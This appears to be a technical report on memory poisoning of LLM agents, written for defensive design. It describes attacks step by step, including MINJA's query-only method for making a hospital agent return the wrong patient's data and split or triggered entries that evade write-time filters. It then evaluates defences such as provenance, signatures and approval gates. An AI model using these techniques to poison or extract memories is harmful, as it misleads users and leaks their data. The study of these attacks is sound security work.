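Torres and colleagues' attack, GhostWriter, targets an office assistant that handles email and calendar invitations. In one example, the attacker sends an email saying that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

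They tested 16 scenarios on five memory systems, each with four fairly small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each store already contained memories from a simulated working week. The results by stage were:

- **Storage.** The false information reached memory in about 98% of attempts.
- **Recall.** With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, the systems recalled it about 94% of the time on average. Some combinations with Gemini and Llama fell to around 60%.
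- **Action.** The assistant behaved as the attacker wanted about 60% of the time on average. The lowest rate was 28%.

The storage rate is high mainly because these systems save almost everything they process. Mem0 and ExpeL, the two that didn't always store the attack, rewrite material before saving it and sometimes lost the harmful part.

Storage rates alone can mislead, because a stored injection may not affect later sessions. When Torres and colleagues sent the assistants a standard prompt injection from another benchmark, it reached memory about as often as GhostWriter but affected later sessions in at most 16.7% of cases. The comparison somewhat favours GhostWriter, since the standard injection was not written for later recall.

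The way a system presents its memories also seems to matter. ExpeL, which stores records of past tasks and shows them to the model as examples rather than facts, had the lowest action rates with GhostWriter. However, the design isn't safer in general, because ExpeL followed the standard injection 92% of the time when first reading it. A low action rate can also result from poor general performance. One system had a rate of only 42% with Llama because it struggled to carry out the user's request at all.

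A planted entry competes with few others in a store that holds one week of memories, so it could be recalled less often for someone who has used an assistant for a year. The three studies also use different tasks, models and attackers, and only two report results for each stage, so their percentages don't show which attack is the most dangerous.

### What the agent's tools allow

An agent can give false advice without using any tools, because it only has to write text that the user then acts on. Once a model in the sleeper study had recalled a false memory about conversation, the memory affected 42% to 85% of related conversations, depending on the model. A user who asks which refrigerator to buy, or whether a financial company is honest, may get an answer that an attacker has influenced.

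An attack that steals information needs a way to send it out. Trojan Hippo depends on the assistant being able to send email. When Das and colleagues blocked outgoing messages in any session that had recalled a memory from an untrusted source, the attack never succeeded.

An agent may still be able to leak data after its email tool is removed. If it can fetch web pages, it can put private information in an address it requests, and if it can edit shared documents, it can leave the information in a comment. The developer's coding assistant may have no tool that anyone would call outbound, but if it follows the false memory and connects to the attacker's database, it may send a username, a password and test data as part of an ordinary connection. An inventory of outbound tools therefore has to include everything that makes a network connection or writes to a place outsiders can read.

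Theft is much harder without any of these channels, as it is behind an air gap, but local damage is still possible. Some of the false memories in the sleeper study would have an agent raise a security alarm's threshold from five failed logins to 50, or calculate everyone's commission at the wrong rate. These actions require only the access to files and settings that the agent needs for its normal work. When results from several attacks and defences are combined, all six models saved false memories about sabotage more often than those about stealing data, with rates of 37.6% and 26.1% for GPT-5.4.

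How much damage a poisoned memory does depends on what the agent may do without asking. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists payments, code deployment, use of credentials, data export and destructive storage operations as permissions that make a recalled memory dangerous. Torres and colleagues' false address is harmless if the assistant only drafts messages and the user checks the recipient. If the assistant sends the messages itself, the user may not notice the problem until a colleague asks why nothing arrived.

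The harm a poisoned memory can do depends on the permissions the agent has when it recalls the memory. An assistant may be unable to send anything when it reads a malicious email and saves a false memory from it, but its owner may give it that ability a month later without considering what is already in the store. Two agents that share a store can create the same problem immediately. If one reads email but can't send it, and the other sends email but never opens the inbox, neither looks capable of the whole attack. But the first can save the false memory and the second can act on it, possibly while working for a different person.

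## Keeping users and tenants apart

Once the team has twenty customers on one memory service, every customer has a valid key and every user has a valid login. They all pass authentication, so the service must also check on each request whose memories the caller may read or change. If this check fails, one customer may read another's notes, or a false memory from one person's session may end up in someone else's prompt.

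### Where to put the boundary

The strictest common design gives each customer a separate database with its own credentials. When a request arrives, the service identifies the customer and connects to that customer's database. A query that doesn't filter by customer still returns only that customer's memories, because the database contains no others. However, the service can still connect to the wrong database, and a background worker with credentials for every database can access every customer's memories.

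Customers can instead have separate stores within one installation. The memory service then checks whether the caller's key grants access to the store named in the request. If a developer forgets that check on one route, as happened with authentication on mcp-memory-service's document routes, a caller can reach any store through that route if they know or can guess its name.

The simplest design puts everyone's memories in one table with a column for the owner. Every query then needs a condition that limits it to the current user, because a single query without it exposes everyone's memories. The condition is also needed in queries that list memories, export them or look for duplicates.

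Some databases can add the owner condition themselves, a feature called row-level security. This protects against a forgotten filter, but the application still has to tell the database who the current user is. Applications usually reuse database connections, so if an application doesn't reset the user between requests, Ben's request may run under Ana's identity.

| Design | What enforces the boundary | What one mistake exposes |
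|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | The credentials for each database | One customer's memories, if the service opens the wrong connection |
| Separate stores | The memory service's check of the caller's grant | Any store the caller can name, through a route without the check |
| One table with an owner column | A condition in every query | Every user's memories, through a query without the condition |

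A namespace can be either an enforced boundary or just a label. In some vector databases, it is a partition that a search can't cross. In Redis Agent Memory, it groups memories within a store, but access grants apply to the whole store. Redis therefore tells developers to check which shared namespaces a user may access and restrict each query to those.

Someone has to upgrade, monitor and back up each database, which is manageable for twenty databases but impractical for a service with thousands of free accounts. A reasonable compromise is to give each customer a separate database or store and use owner filters to separate colleagues within it, since a leak within one company usually does less damage than a leak to a competitor.

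### Filtering before or after the search

When users' memories share a table, a service can select the requesting user's memories and then rank them by similarity to the request, or it can rank everyone's memories, take the best matches and discard other people's.

Filtering afterwards can leave the user with nothing. Suppose 100 users have equal numbers of memories in the store, and the service takes the ten best matches before it discards any. If ownership had no effect on the ranking, the chance that none of the ten belonged to the person asking would be

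0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

The real odds should be better, because people's requests tend to resemble their own memories. But a search can still return nothing even when the user has a relevant memory in the store.

Filtering memories by owner after the search brings other people's memories out of the database and into the service before the service removes them. They may then end up in a debugging log or go to another model that reorders the results. An attacker can also interfere with users who never see the attacker's memories. If the search returns ten results, an attacker who saves hundreds of entries on a common subject can fill all ten places. The service then discards those entries, and the victim's agent recalls nothing.

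Filtering first avoids these problems but can be harder to do quickly. Many vector databases use an index that links each entry to similar ones, and a search follows the links. When only one entry in a hundred belongs to the right user, the search may run out of links to permitted entries. The database can then compare the request with each of the user's memories, which is fast enough for a few thousand.

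Developers can't always tell which method they are using, because some databases accept an owner condition in the query but apply it only after searching the index. A simple test is to give one user a few memories in a very large store and check whether that user's searches find them.

### Why an owner ID doesn't prove identity

A correct filter still returns the wrong person's memories if the user can change the owner ID it filters on. Suppose the assistant's web page sends the ID with each request. A user whose ID is user-42 can change it to user-99 with the browser's built-in tools, and the service will return user-99's memories. Redis tells developers to take the ID from the login session or a verified token, and not to trust one supplied by a browser.

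An ID chosen by the model is no better. If the memory search tool has a field for the owner, the model fills it in from whatever is in its prompt, which may include a hostile document or a user's claim to be somebody else. The model may also confuse two colleagues with the same name. The application should set the owner itself and leave the field out of the tool. Redis' connector for LangGraph takes the owner from the run's configuration, which is sensible as long as the application puts a verified ID there.

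Developers can also undo the filter by accident when they combine it with other conditions. A query for memories that belong to user-42 or concern travel returns everyone's travel memories. Redis warns about this because its filters have an "ANY" option that joins conditions with "or". The owner has to be a separate, required condition.

Knowing a record's ID doesn't prove that a user has permission to access it either. Some of Redis' routes for fetching or changing a single record don't accept an owner filter, so the application has to check the owner each time. Redis' sample program compares a session's owner with the current user and stops if they differ.

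### Ownership enforcement in Redis Agent Memory

In Redis' cloud service, the application has to do all of these checks. The self-hosted version can do some of them on the server through a setting called ownership enforcement, which is off by default.

Suppose Ana and Ben work for the same company, and the coding assistant's key has a grant to read and write in the company's store. While the setting is off, that grant covers the whole store. The owner's name on each memory is only a label, so if the assistant doesn't filter by owner, Ana's agent can recall Ben's memories.

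With the setting on, the server compares each record's owner with the user ID in a verified token, which the assistant sends along with its key. If Ana asks for one of Ben's personal records by its ID, she gets the reply "404 Not Found". A "forbidden" reply would confirm that the record exists. Her searches can't return it either, whatever filters she uses.

Ana also can't save a memory in Ben's name, even in a shared namespace, because the server rejects any memory whose owner doesn't match her token. She can still save a false memory under her own name, but anyone investigating it would start with the right account.

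Any caller with the necessary grant for a store can access its shared records. The server doesn't check who belongs to which team, so if payroll and engineering use one store, an engineer's agent may be able to read a shared payroll note. Redis recommends separate stores and grants for teams that need the server to keep their records apart.

Redis describes a test with two users, Ana and Ben. The operator chooses three existing sessions: one belonging to each user and one in a shared namespace. The operator requests all three with an ordinary key and Ana's token, and should be able to read Ana's session and the shared one (status code 200) but get a "not found" error (404) for Ben's. The operator then repeats the test with Ben's token and swaps the two personal sessions.

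The two successful requests are necessary because a server that refused everything would also hide Ben's session. A 401 reply means there is a problem with the token, so it doesn't show whether users are isolated. Redis also tells operators to send a request with a key but no user token. That request must not retrieve personal records or create a session under a named person.

The sample commands only fetch sessions by ID, although Redis' instructions say that neither user should be able to search for the other's records. Search may run through different code, so it needs its own test. An operator could put an unusual phrase in one of Ben's memories and search for it as Ana.

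Some mistakes would go undetected by all of these tests. Redis warns developers not to change the user token on a shared client while that client is handling several requests at once. If they do, Ana's request may go out with Ben's token, and the server will return Ben's memories to Ana even though it checked the token correctly. A test that sends one request at a time is unlikely to catch this.

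User IDs also have to match exactly, including capitalization. If the company changes its login system and Ana's ID changes with it, her old memories stay under the old ID and no longer appear in her searches. That is annoying for Ana, but much better than a loose match that shows her someone else's memories.

### Caches, summaries, backups and deletion

A memory service often keeps copies of its data that the owner filter doesn't cover. Suppose it caches recall results under the text of each request. If Ben sends the same request as Ana, he gets her memories from the cache without a search. The cache has to keep results separate for each user and memory store. This is more urgent when the cache also matches similar requests, because Ben then doesn't need to use Ana's exact words.

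Redis Agent Memory can produce reusable summaries of selected memories, called Summary Views. Each view keeps the access policy that applied when it was created, so an operator who turns on ownership enforcement has to replace the existing views. A summary of several people's memories has no natural single owner, so the safe rule is to show it only to people who are allowed to read every memory in it.

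Backups of a shared table usually contain every customer's data. If one customer asks to restore last week's memories, the operator has to restore only that customer's rows. Restoring the whole backup would also bring back entries that people had deleted since the backup, including poisoned ones. The operator can prevent this by keeping a separate record of deletions and reapplying them after each restore.

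When a customer with a separate database leaves, the operator can delete the database. If customers share a table, the operator has to find and delete the customer's rows, the corresponding entries in the search index, any cached results and any summaries. Old backups may keep copies for months afterward.

Encrypting each customer's data with a different key makes deletion easier, because destroying the key makes the encrypted copies unreadable wherever they are. Facts the service has already copied into a shared store remain readable, since those copies use another key.

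### A leak between customers at Asana

Asana, which makes project management software, had a failure of this kind in 2025. Its MCP server, which lets AI tools read a customer's projects and tasks, isn't a memory store, but it has to keep customers apart in much the same way. Asana told customers that a bug could have exposed information from their accounts to other users of the server (quoted in UpGuard, 2025).

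The exposed information may have included task details, comments and uploaded files, and Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected (Security Boulevard, *SaaS Security Alert*, 2025). The exposure was limited to what an MCP user had permission to see. Asana said no hacking was involved, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another company's data.

UpGuard says the bug appears to have been present since the server's release on 1 May, about five weeks before Asana found it on 4 June and took the server offline. Asana described the outage as maintenance in its status updates until 16 June, when it first mentioned a bug there (updates copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana*, 2025). It notified customers the same day and brought the server back online on 17 June.

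Asana's incident report doesn't explain the coding error, as Lyons noted in The Register. It could have been a missing filter, a badly designed cache or something else. The case shows that customer isolation can fail in an established company's product, but other developers can't learn from it which mistake to look for.

Asana also asked customers to review what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that belonged to someone else. This is much harder when an agent has memory, because the agent may have saved a fact from another company's task without recording whose task it was.

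### Poisoning by an ordinary user

Anyone allowed to use a shared store can try to poison it, without hiding instructions in a document. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MINJA, an attack in which the attacker only sends requests and reads the replies.

MINJA targets agents that save past requests together with the reasoning that answered them. When a similar request arrives, the agent recalls a few of these records and uses them as worked examples. Suppose a hospital's agent works this way, and an attacker wants colleagues who ask about patient A to get patient B's data:

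1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a claim that A's records are now stored under B.
2. The agent accepts the claim. Its reasoning starts with the supposed move and goes on to look up patient B. The service saves the request and the reasoning as an example.
3. The attacker asks more questions about patient A and shortens the claim each time. The agent now recalls its own earlier examples, so it needs less and less prompting. Eventually the attacker can leave out the claim entirely and the agent still looks up patient B.
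4. A colleague asks a normal question about patient A. The agent recalls the attacker's records because the questions look alike, copies their reasoning and returns the wrong patient's data.

The shortening matters because the service chooses examples whose saved requests closely resemble the new one. Attaching a strange claim to a saved request would make it less similar to the colleague's question.

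The attack works only if all users share a memory store. Dong and colleagues argue that this is common in existing agent frameworks, partly because agents perform better with many examples. They wrongly cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as a way for users to share saved memories. That setting lets OpenAI use conversations for training, but it doesn't put one person's memories into another person's prompts.

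An attacker could get around separate memories by hijacking an account, but would then reach only the memories in that account, so separation would still limit the damage.

People usually quote MINJA's results as over 95% for injection and over 70% for attack success. The injection rate is how often the agent produced the intended false reasoning in reply to the attacker, and the attack success rate is how often it did so in reply to a later, ordinary request about the victim. Dong and colleagues tested six combinations of agent, model and dataset, and the rates averaged 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for attack success.

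The injection success rate exceeded 95% in all six combinations, but the attack success rate exceeded 70% in only three. Attack success ranged from 57.0% when the attacker swapped patients to 98.9% for a shopping agent running GPT-4o. The quoted figures are accurate as averages, but they make the results seem more uniform than they were.

### MINJA against a store with genuine records

Dong and colleagues mixed the attacker's requests with genuine ones, usually 50, but none of the genuine requests mentioned the victim, so everything in the store about patient A came from the attacker. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested what happens when the store already holds genuine records about the patient.

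The experiment used a health-record agent with one memory shared by all the hospital's staff. The memory started with six records, four on unrelated health questions and two about the victim. The table shows how often the agent looked up the wrong patient.

| Earlier records | Examples recalled | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 52.9% |
| Six | 3 | 6.7% | 0% |
| Six | 5 | 20% | 13.3% |
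| Six | 10 | 38% | 27.3% |

The genuine records displaced the false ones because this agent ranks saved requests by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. If the attacker adds a 100-character claim to a question, the saved version is 100 edits away from the plain question. A short genuine question about the same patient can easily be closer. When the agent recalls ten examples, both kinds of record fit, and the attack regains some of its effectiveness. Increasing the number of attack requests from two to four made little difference on its own.

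The fall is striking, but Sunil and colleagues tested only one pair of patients and one question, with two small, older models. MINJA's experiments compared requests by embedding, which may rank them quite differently. In Sunil and colleagues' example of shortening, the shorter version still contains the false claim, so they may also have tested a weaker form of the attack. Their injection rates seem partly to measure whether the agent recalled the false record, so comparing them with MINJA's would be a mistake.

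The two papers disagree less than they appear to from their headline numbers. Dong and colleagues also varied the number of genuine requests, and the attack's success rate in swapping patients fell from 68.9% with 25 genuine requests to 31.1% with 100. They think this happened because questions about patients are short and similar, so genuine records compete more strongly with false ones. But the success rate stayed above 80% in the other two settings they tested, where the attacker swapped medications or products.

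Sunil and colleagues conclude that a real hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack, but a test with six records can't support that conclusion. Protection depends on how many genuine records resemble the victim's request, so a large store doesn't protect every patient equally. A newly admitted patient has no earlier records, although similar questions about other patients might still crowd out the attacker's. The developer's team is similarly exposed each time it starts a new project.

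### Contamination without an attacker

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *PerMIT* that when users share state, one person's memory can mislead another even without an adversary.

Suppose Ana uses Windows and tells the assistant to run the tests with a particular script. The service stores a memory that the tests should run with that script, but omits that Ana uses Windows. Ben uses Linux. His agent recalls the memory, tries a script that can't work on his machine, and perhaps starts changing the project to make it work. Ana's instruction was correct and contained nothing that a filter for malicious content should reject.

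The error comes from saving a statement without recording whom it applies to. A service can reduce the problem by keeping memories personal unless someone chooses to share them, and by storing each statement with its conditions, such as the operating system it applies to. Developers can request those conditions in the extraction prompt, though the model may still leave them out.

Group conversations can also mix up users' memories. In Redis Agent Memory, the first person to write in a session becomes its owner, and extracted memories inherit that owner. If Ana writes first in a session she shares with Ben, a preference that Ben mentions could be stored as one of Ana's memories. Applications that support group chats need to record who made each statement before they extract memories from it.

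### Getting an agent to reveal other people's memories

An agent that uses shared examples can also leak them. When it answers an attacker, its prompt contains other users' earlier requests, and the attacker can ask the agent to repeat them. MEXTRA, a memory extraction attack published in 2025, did this just by sending prompts to two research agents, one of which handled health records.

Each request exposes only the few records that the agent recalls for it, so the attacker has to keep changing the subject to see more of the store. This makes the attack slower than copying a database. A service could limit it by watching for users who ask about an unusual range of subjects, though a patient attacker could spread the requests over weeks.

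Telling the model to keep its examples confidential is a weak defence, because an attacker can ask it to translate them or to write a new one much like them. Filtering records by owner before recall is much stronger, since the model can't reveal a record that never reached its prompt. However, this filtering means giving up shared examples.

A service that needs shared examples can at least remove personal details before saving the examples. An agent can learn from a record how to calculate the length of a hospital stay, even if the record doesn't include a real patient's number. Redis lets operators exclude sensitive data from automatic extraction, but the exclusions don't apply when an application saves a memory directly. Such an application needs its own check for sensitive data.

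### Weighing the benefits of a shared store

Sharing a store multiplies the effect of each memory in it. Take the invented numbers from the earlier calculation, with a 0.8 chance that the agent saves the false memory, and let 0.2 now be each user's chance of coming to harm from it. If the entry stays with one user, the expected number of victims is 0.16. If 100 people share the store, it is

0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16

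The figure of 16 victims is an average over many attempts. In a fifth of them, the false memory is never saved and nobody is harmed. In the rest, there are 20 victims on average. The overall average stays at 16 even if the users all ask similar questions, so that the attack mostly succeeds or fails against all of them together.

The attacker could also expect 16 victims from 100 separate stores, but would have to attack all 100 users. The 0.2 is probably too high for many shared stores, because some of the 100 people may never work on the subject, and genuine memories compete with the false one.

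A shared store spreads useful memories in the same way. If one developer discovers that a script wipes the customer database, a shared warning can protect the other 99. False entries are also faster to correct, since deleting one from a shared store removes it for everyone, whereas with 100 separate stores someone has to find every copy.

There is some experimental evidence for the benefits. Jiang and colleagues had groups of up to 90 agents build shared knowledge bases on a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. A new agent with access to this knowledge did significantly better on unseen telecom tasks than one without it.

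Their system lets other agents use a shared entry without rechecking it only after enough separate identities have confirmed it. None of the direct injections they tested received enough confirmations. The protection depends on how many identities an attacker can obtain, so it would suit a company with verified staff accounts better than a public service where one person can register many accounts. Confirmation also doesn't prove that an entry is true, since 90 agents could all confirm the same plausible mistake.

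For the team's product, sharing makes most sense for build commands, known faults and other facts about a project that colleagues would otherwise rediscover. Personal preferences should stay with the person who expressed them. Sharing between customers is much less useful, because one company's database address is useless to another. A leak or a poisoned entry would also reach people who never agreed to trust each other.

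## Checking, tracing and undoing what memory contains

Separate stores limit how far a poisoned entry can spread, but they don't keep it out of the store it first enters. The first chance to stop the entry is just before the service saves it.

### Filters at the point of writing

A write-time filter examines each proposed memory and decides whether to store it. It may look for typical prompt injection phrases, compare the new entry with existing ones, or ask a language model for a verdict. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested such filters with ten language models on 1,227 attacks of three kinds:

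- **Single entry.** One record contains the whole falsehood, for example that a company's production interface has moved to the attacker's address.
- **Split.** Several records look harmless separately. One mentions that there are two deployment environments, another that the new one is faster, and a third gives its address.
- **Triggered.** The record applies only in a particular situation, such as an instruction to copy an outside address on the month-end financial report.

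The first three columns of the table show how often the agent did what the attacker wanted. The last shows how often it did its task correctly when there was no attack.

| Defence | Single entry | Split | Triggered | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Language model as judge at writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
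| PromptGuard, an injection detector | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% | 93.3% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 94.0% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The consistency check stopped most single-entry attacks but missed many split and triggered attacks. It may run before all the pieces of a split attack have arrived, and it runs before anyone has made the request that sets off a triggered attack. Gao and colleagues call these structural blind spots, which is a bit strong, since the check still cut both kinds of attack by more than half.

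The benchmark probably makes split attacks look more reliable than they are, because human reviewers dropped or repaired many cases in which the pieces failed to work together. On the other hand, the agents recalled only three records at a time, and a service that recalls ten would be more likely to bring all the pieces into one prompt.

A filter for harmful entries will also block some legitimate ones. The last column of the table suggests that this does almost no harm when the entries are ordinary background information, but the tests didn't cover memories that are true but surprising. If the team really moves its staging database, the new address contradicts what the store already contains, just as an attacker's address would. A consistency check favors existing entries, so it could also block the correction of an earlier false one.

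Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, measured this trade-off for attacks disguised as ordinary notes. A language model scored each memory for maliciousness, and Louck varied the score at which the system blocked it. At the strictest useful setting, 3.7% of attacks succeeded, but only a third of legitimate actions went through. When every legitimate action went through, 25.9% of attacks succeeded. The test had only 27 legitimate cases, so the figures are rough.

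Most proposed memories are legitimate, so even a filter with a low error rate can block more legitimate memories than poisoned ones. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 memories, five of them poisoned, and a filter catches 80% of the poisoned ones while wrongly blocking 5% of the rest. It blocks four poisoned memories and about 50 legitimate ones. Silently discarding all 54 would lose a lot of useful information, so the service should hold them for review. If nobody has time to review them all, it makes sense to review only those that contain addresses, payment details or permissions.

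### What a signature proves

A service can sign each memory when saving it and check the signature at recall. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) does this with HMAC, which computes a short tag from the entry and a secret key. If someone without the key changes the entry, it will almost certainly fail the check.

The tag proves only that a program with the key signed this exact text, not that the text is true. When the coding assistant saves the false database address from the hostile README, it uses the normal write path, so the service signs the entry like any other. In Sharma's tests, signatures stopped every attack that put entries directly into the database, but 93% to 100% of attacks with validly signed entries succeeded.

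HMAC uses the same key to create and check tags, so a tag identifies the signing service, not the user. To trace an entry to a person, the service has to sign a verified user ID along with the entry. Sharma's tag covers the text, the session and the time. An attacker with access to the database could therefore restore an entry the team had deleted, along with its old tag, and the check would accept it. Preventing this requires a separate record of which entries are current.

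The signing program has to be harder to reach than the database. If an attacker who gets into the database can also read the key or use the program to sign entries, the tags are worthless. Replacing the key regularly limits the damage from a stolen key, but in Sharma's design it also invalidates every earlier memory. A real service would have to re-sign old entries, and should check them first to avoid signing forgeries.

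### SMSR: random samples and a vote

Sharma adds a second defence for poisoned entries with valid signatures:

1. The service retrieves the 20 signed entries that best match the request.
2. It picks five of them at random, and the model answers using only those five. It repeats this until it has five answers, each from a fresh sample.
3. A second model, acting as judge, labels each answer correct, malicious or neither.
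4. The service returns an answer with the most common label.

If one of the 20 entries is poisoned, it has a 5/20 = 0.25 chance of being in any one sample. To win a majority, it has to be in at least three of the five. The probability of that is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

The defence guarantees that an attack with one poisoned entry succeeds at most 10.4% of the time, even if the model treats every false entry it reads as true. In 450 trials, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. Sharma also ran a more realistic test in which the attacker only talked to the agent and the agent wrote the false memory itself. In that test, the defence reduced the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

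The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned entries grows. With two among the 20, the limit is 40.2%, and with three it is 68.4%. The guarantee is also weak for a small store, where one poisoned entry among 11 gives a limit of 41.5%. An operator therefore has to restrict how many entries one attacker can add, and Sharma suggests per-user quotas and a check for near-duplicates.

The proof also does not match the algorithm, because it assumes that the attack needs three malicious answers out of five, while the algorithm returns the most common of three labels. Two malicious answers can tie with two correct ones if the fifth has the third label, so the guarantee holds only if ties never go to the malicious answer. With seven samples, three malicious answers could beat two correct ones and two with the third label.

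Another difficulty is that the judge had a known correct answer and a known false one for each test scenario, which a company wouldn't have for its employees' real questions. If the judge could reliably recognise false answers without these reference answers, the company could discard the false ones and would hardly need the vote.

Random sampling also suppresses correct facts that few entries contain. A correct fact that appears in only one of the 20 entries has the same 10.4% chance of reaching three samples as a false one. Sharma reports that correct answers to ordinary questions fell only from 90% to 85%, but this apparently comes from a store of ten entries, where each sample contains half of them. The drop could be considerably larger with 20 entries.

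Each question takes ten model calls instead of one. Running them in parallel keeps the delay to about double, but the operator still pays for all ten. A simpler defence without a guarantee did slightly better in the same setting, with 3.8% of attacks succeeding. It ignores memory whenever the model would have answered differently without it. This would presumably also discard most true facts about a company, since the model can't supply those without memory either.

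### The lowest trust level among the sources

Provenance is a record of where a memory came from and the steps by which it was written. A service can use this record to decide what a memory may be used for, without judging whether the text looks suspicious.

The record of where a memory came from has to survive rewriting. Louck describes three ways untrusted content can come to look trustworthy: the agent can paraphrase a web page into what looks like its own note, a trusted tool can repeat text that an attacker supplied, or several planted entries can agree with each other. Louck proposes giving each memory a trust level based on the channel it arrived through, and giving anything derived from several sources the lowest of their levels.

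Suppose the developer also lets the agent pay bills. The developer tells it that they owe a printing company €400 and want to pay by Friday. The agent looks up the company, finds a web page with a bank account number, and saves a summary containing the amount, the deadline and the account number. The amount and deadline came from a trusted user, but the account number came from an untrusted page, so the whole summary is untrusted.

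On Thursday the developer asks what they owe the printer. The agent may use the summary to answer, ideally mentioning the web page. The developer then tells it to pay. The account number came from the page, so the summary can't authorise the payment. The agent needs either the developer's approval for a payment of this amount to this account, or confirmation of the account from two independent trusted sources, perhaps the company's supplier register and the bank.

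The rule is cautious, and here it lowers the trust level of the €400 figure that the developer typed. A service can avoid this by storing the developer's statement separately with its own trust level. Otherwise, an agent that often reads outside documents will gradually fill its store with memories it can't act on.

### Origin-bound authority

Louck's full design, TMA-NM, enforces this rule with a check before each consequential action, such as making a payment, changing settings or sending data out. A user's approval covers one specific action and works only once, so the agent can't reuse it for a different account.

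The proof uses a simplified model of the system with three memories and at most two sessions. A program checked all 3,270 reachable states of this model and found none in which untrusted memory caused a consequential action without the required confirmation. Louck extends the result to any number of memories and sessions, partly with another machine check and partly with an argument by hand. The guarantee doesn't cover the agent's answers, so a poisoned memory can still make the agent recommend a bad supplier.

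A deployment has to get three things right for the guarantee to hold:

- **The trust levels.** The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found put a company's text into what looks like the user's own message. A service that labels everything in the message box as coming from the user would give that text the highest level. The same goes for anything a user pastes in without reading it closely.
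- **The independence of sources.** Two interfaces run by one vendor should count as one source. When Louck simulated an attacker who controlled two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring three sources stopped them.
- **The link between memory and action.** The service has to know which memory supplied the account number. If the model pieces the number together from several fragments in its prompt, the service may lose track of the source.

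In tests with eight models, direct attacks succeeded 84% of the time against an undefended agent, and disguised attacks succeeded 68% of the time. Neither type succeeded against TMA-NM in 192 attempts each. This result mostly follows from the rule, because the tests supplied correct trust levels. A trial with Mem0 is a bit more informative, because the trust levels survived when Mem0 rewrote the text. The attacks succeeded in half of the undefended runs in that trial and in none of the 96 defended runs.

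The check takes about a millionth of a second, so the main burden is the time users spend approving actions. TMA-NM allowed the same confirmed actions as the undefended agent, but it required the user to approve every action based on unconfirmed outside information. Louck didn't measure how often that would happen in real use. A large company may have a supplier register and a bank connection that the agent can use to confirm information, but someone paying a plumber probably has neither.

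### PerMIT: approving the exact text

PerMIT, the system Jiang and colleagues used to build shared knowledge bases, is stricter than TMA-NM, which lets the agent read untrusted memories but not act on them. PerMIT also prevents the model that plans the work from reading them. That model receives a handle, a placeholder for the text, while a separate model with no tools searches the untrusted memories.

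To pay the printer, the agent would pass the handle for the account number to the payment tool without reading the number. PerMIT then shows the exact number, its source and the user's original request to a person or a language model, who accepts or rejects the number. If the reviewer accepts it, PerMIT saves a trusted copy for use with that tool and leaves the untrusted original unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues prove two properties. First, any value that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what someone approved for that tool. Second, if two runs have the same typed input and the same random choices by the model but different untrusted memories, the agent does the same things in both, as long as PerMIT displays the same things and receives the same decisions. Hidden text can therefore influence the agent only through what the approver sees.

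Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, was used to check the single-user core of both proofs for runs of any length. The proofs for community sharing and some batch operations are on paper only. Until the paper is published, the Lean files are available only on request.

The proofs assume that the software labels sources correctly, never alters a stored entry and displays the real value. They also assume that whoever approves a value intends the agent to use it. Approval covers a value and a tool but not an amount, purpose or date. After the developer approves the printer's account once, the agent can pay it again without asking. Louck's single-use approvals avoid this but cause more interruptions.

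On the Trojan Hippo benchmark, no attack succeeded when a language model decided which values PerMIT accepted. But even when PerMIT accepted every value, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, so the verifiers may have had few harmful values to reject. The result is good evidence for PerMIT as a whole but weaker evidence that a language model can recognise a bad value.

The same verifiers often rejected harmless values. In the main tests, models checking their own requests rejected 9% to 14% of harmless values, and two small Qwen models rejected 8% to 32%. With Kimi K2.5 as the agent, the larger Qwen verifier reduced the average score on useful tasks from 91% to 71%. PerMIT requested a decision about once per task, and people asked that often may start accepting requests without reading them, which would undermine the assumption about approval.

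Jiang and colleagues also found a sound rule that failed in code. One of Das and colleagues' defences blocks outgoing messages once the assistant has read untrusted material. In the supplied code, the email search tool recorded the untrusted material in one place, but the blocking code checked another. With GLM-5, two attacks in 20 got through in each of two memory setups. The assistant sent messages that the rule should have blocked, though the logs don't show whether poisoned memories caused it to do so.

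### Logs, review and expiry

Some false memories will get past these defenses, so the operator needs a way to find and remove them. A useful audit log records each write and its sources, each recall, and each action. If the log records only writes, an investigator can see when the false database address entered memory, but not which agents used it.

Louck makes the log tamper-evident with a hash chain, in which each record includes a short fingerprint of the one before. Changing an old record breaks every later link. An intruder with full control of the log could rebuild the whole chain, so the operator should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to another system. Removing the log from TMA-NM did not change how many attacks succeeded in Louck's tests, because the log only helps people investigate afterwards.

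User review works best when there is little to read. Hardly anyone will read the 1,500 facts in a store like Hunter's, but a developer might look at the four memories a session just added, especially if each one shows its source. The system should show the stored text, not the agent's description of it, because an agent under attack may leave out the false entry, as happened in the MemGhost tests.

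Expiry can remove dormant false memories that nobody notices. Provenance makes expiry more precise, because the service can keep what the user typed and let unconfirmed notes from web pages expire after a few weeks. The operator should make sure that summarising a note doesn't reset its expiry date.

### Quarantine and rollback

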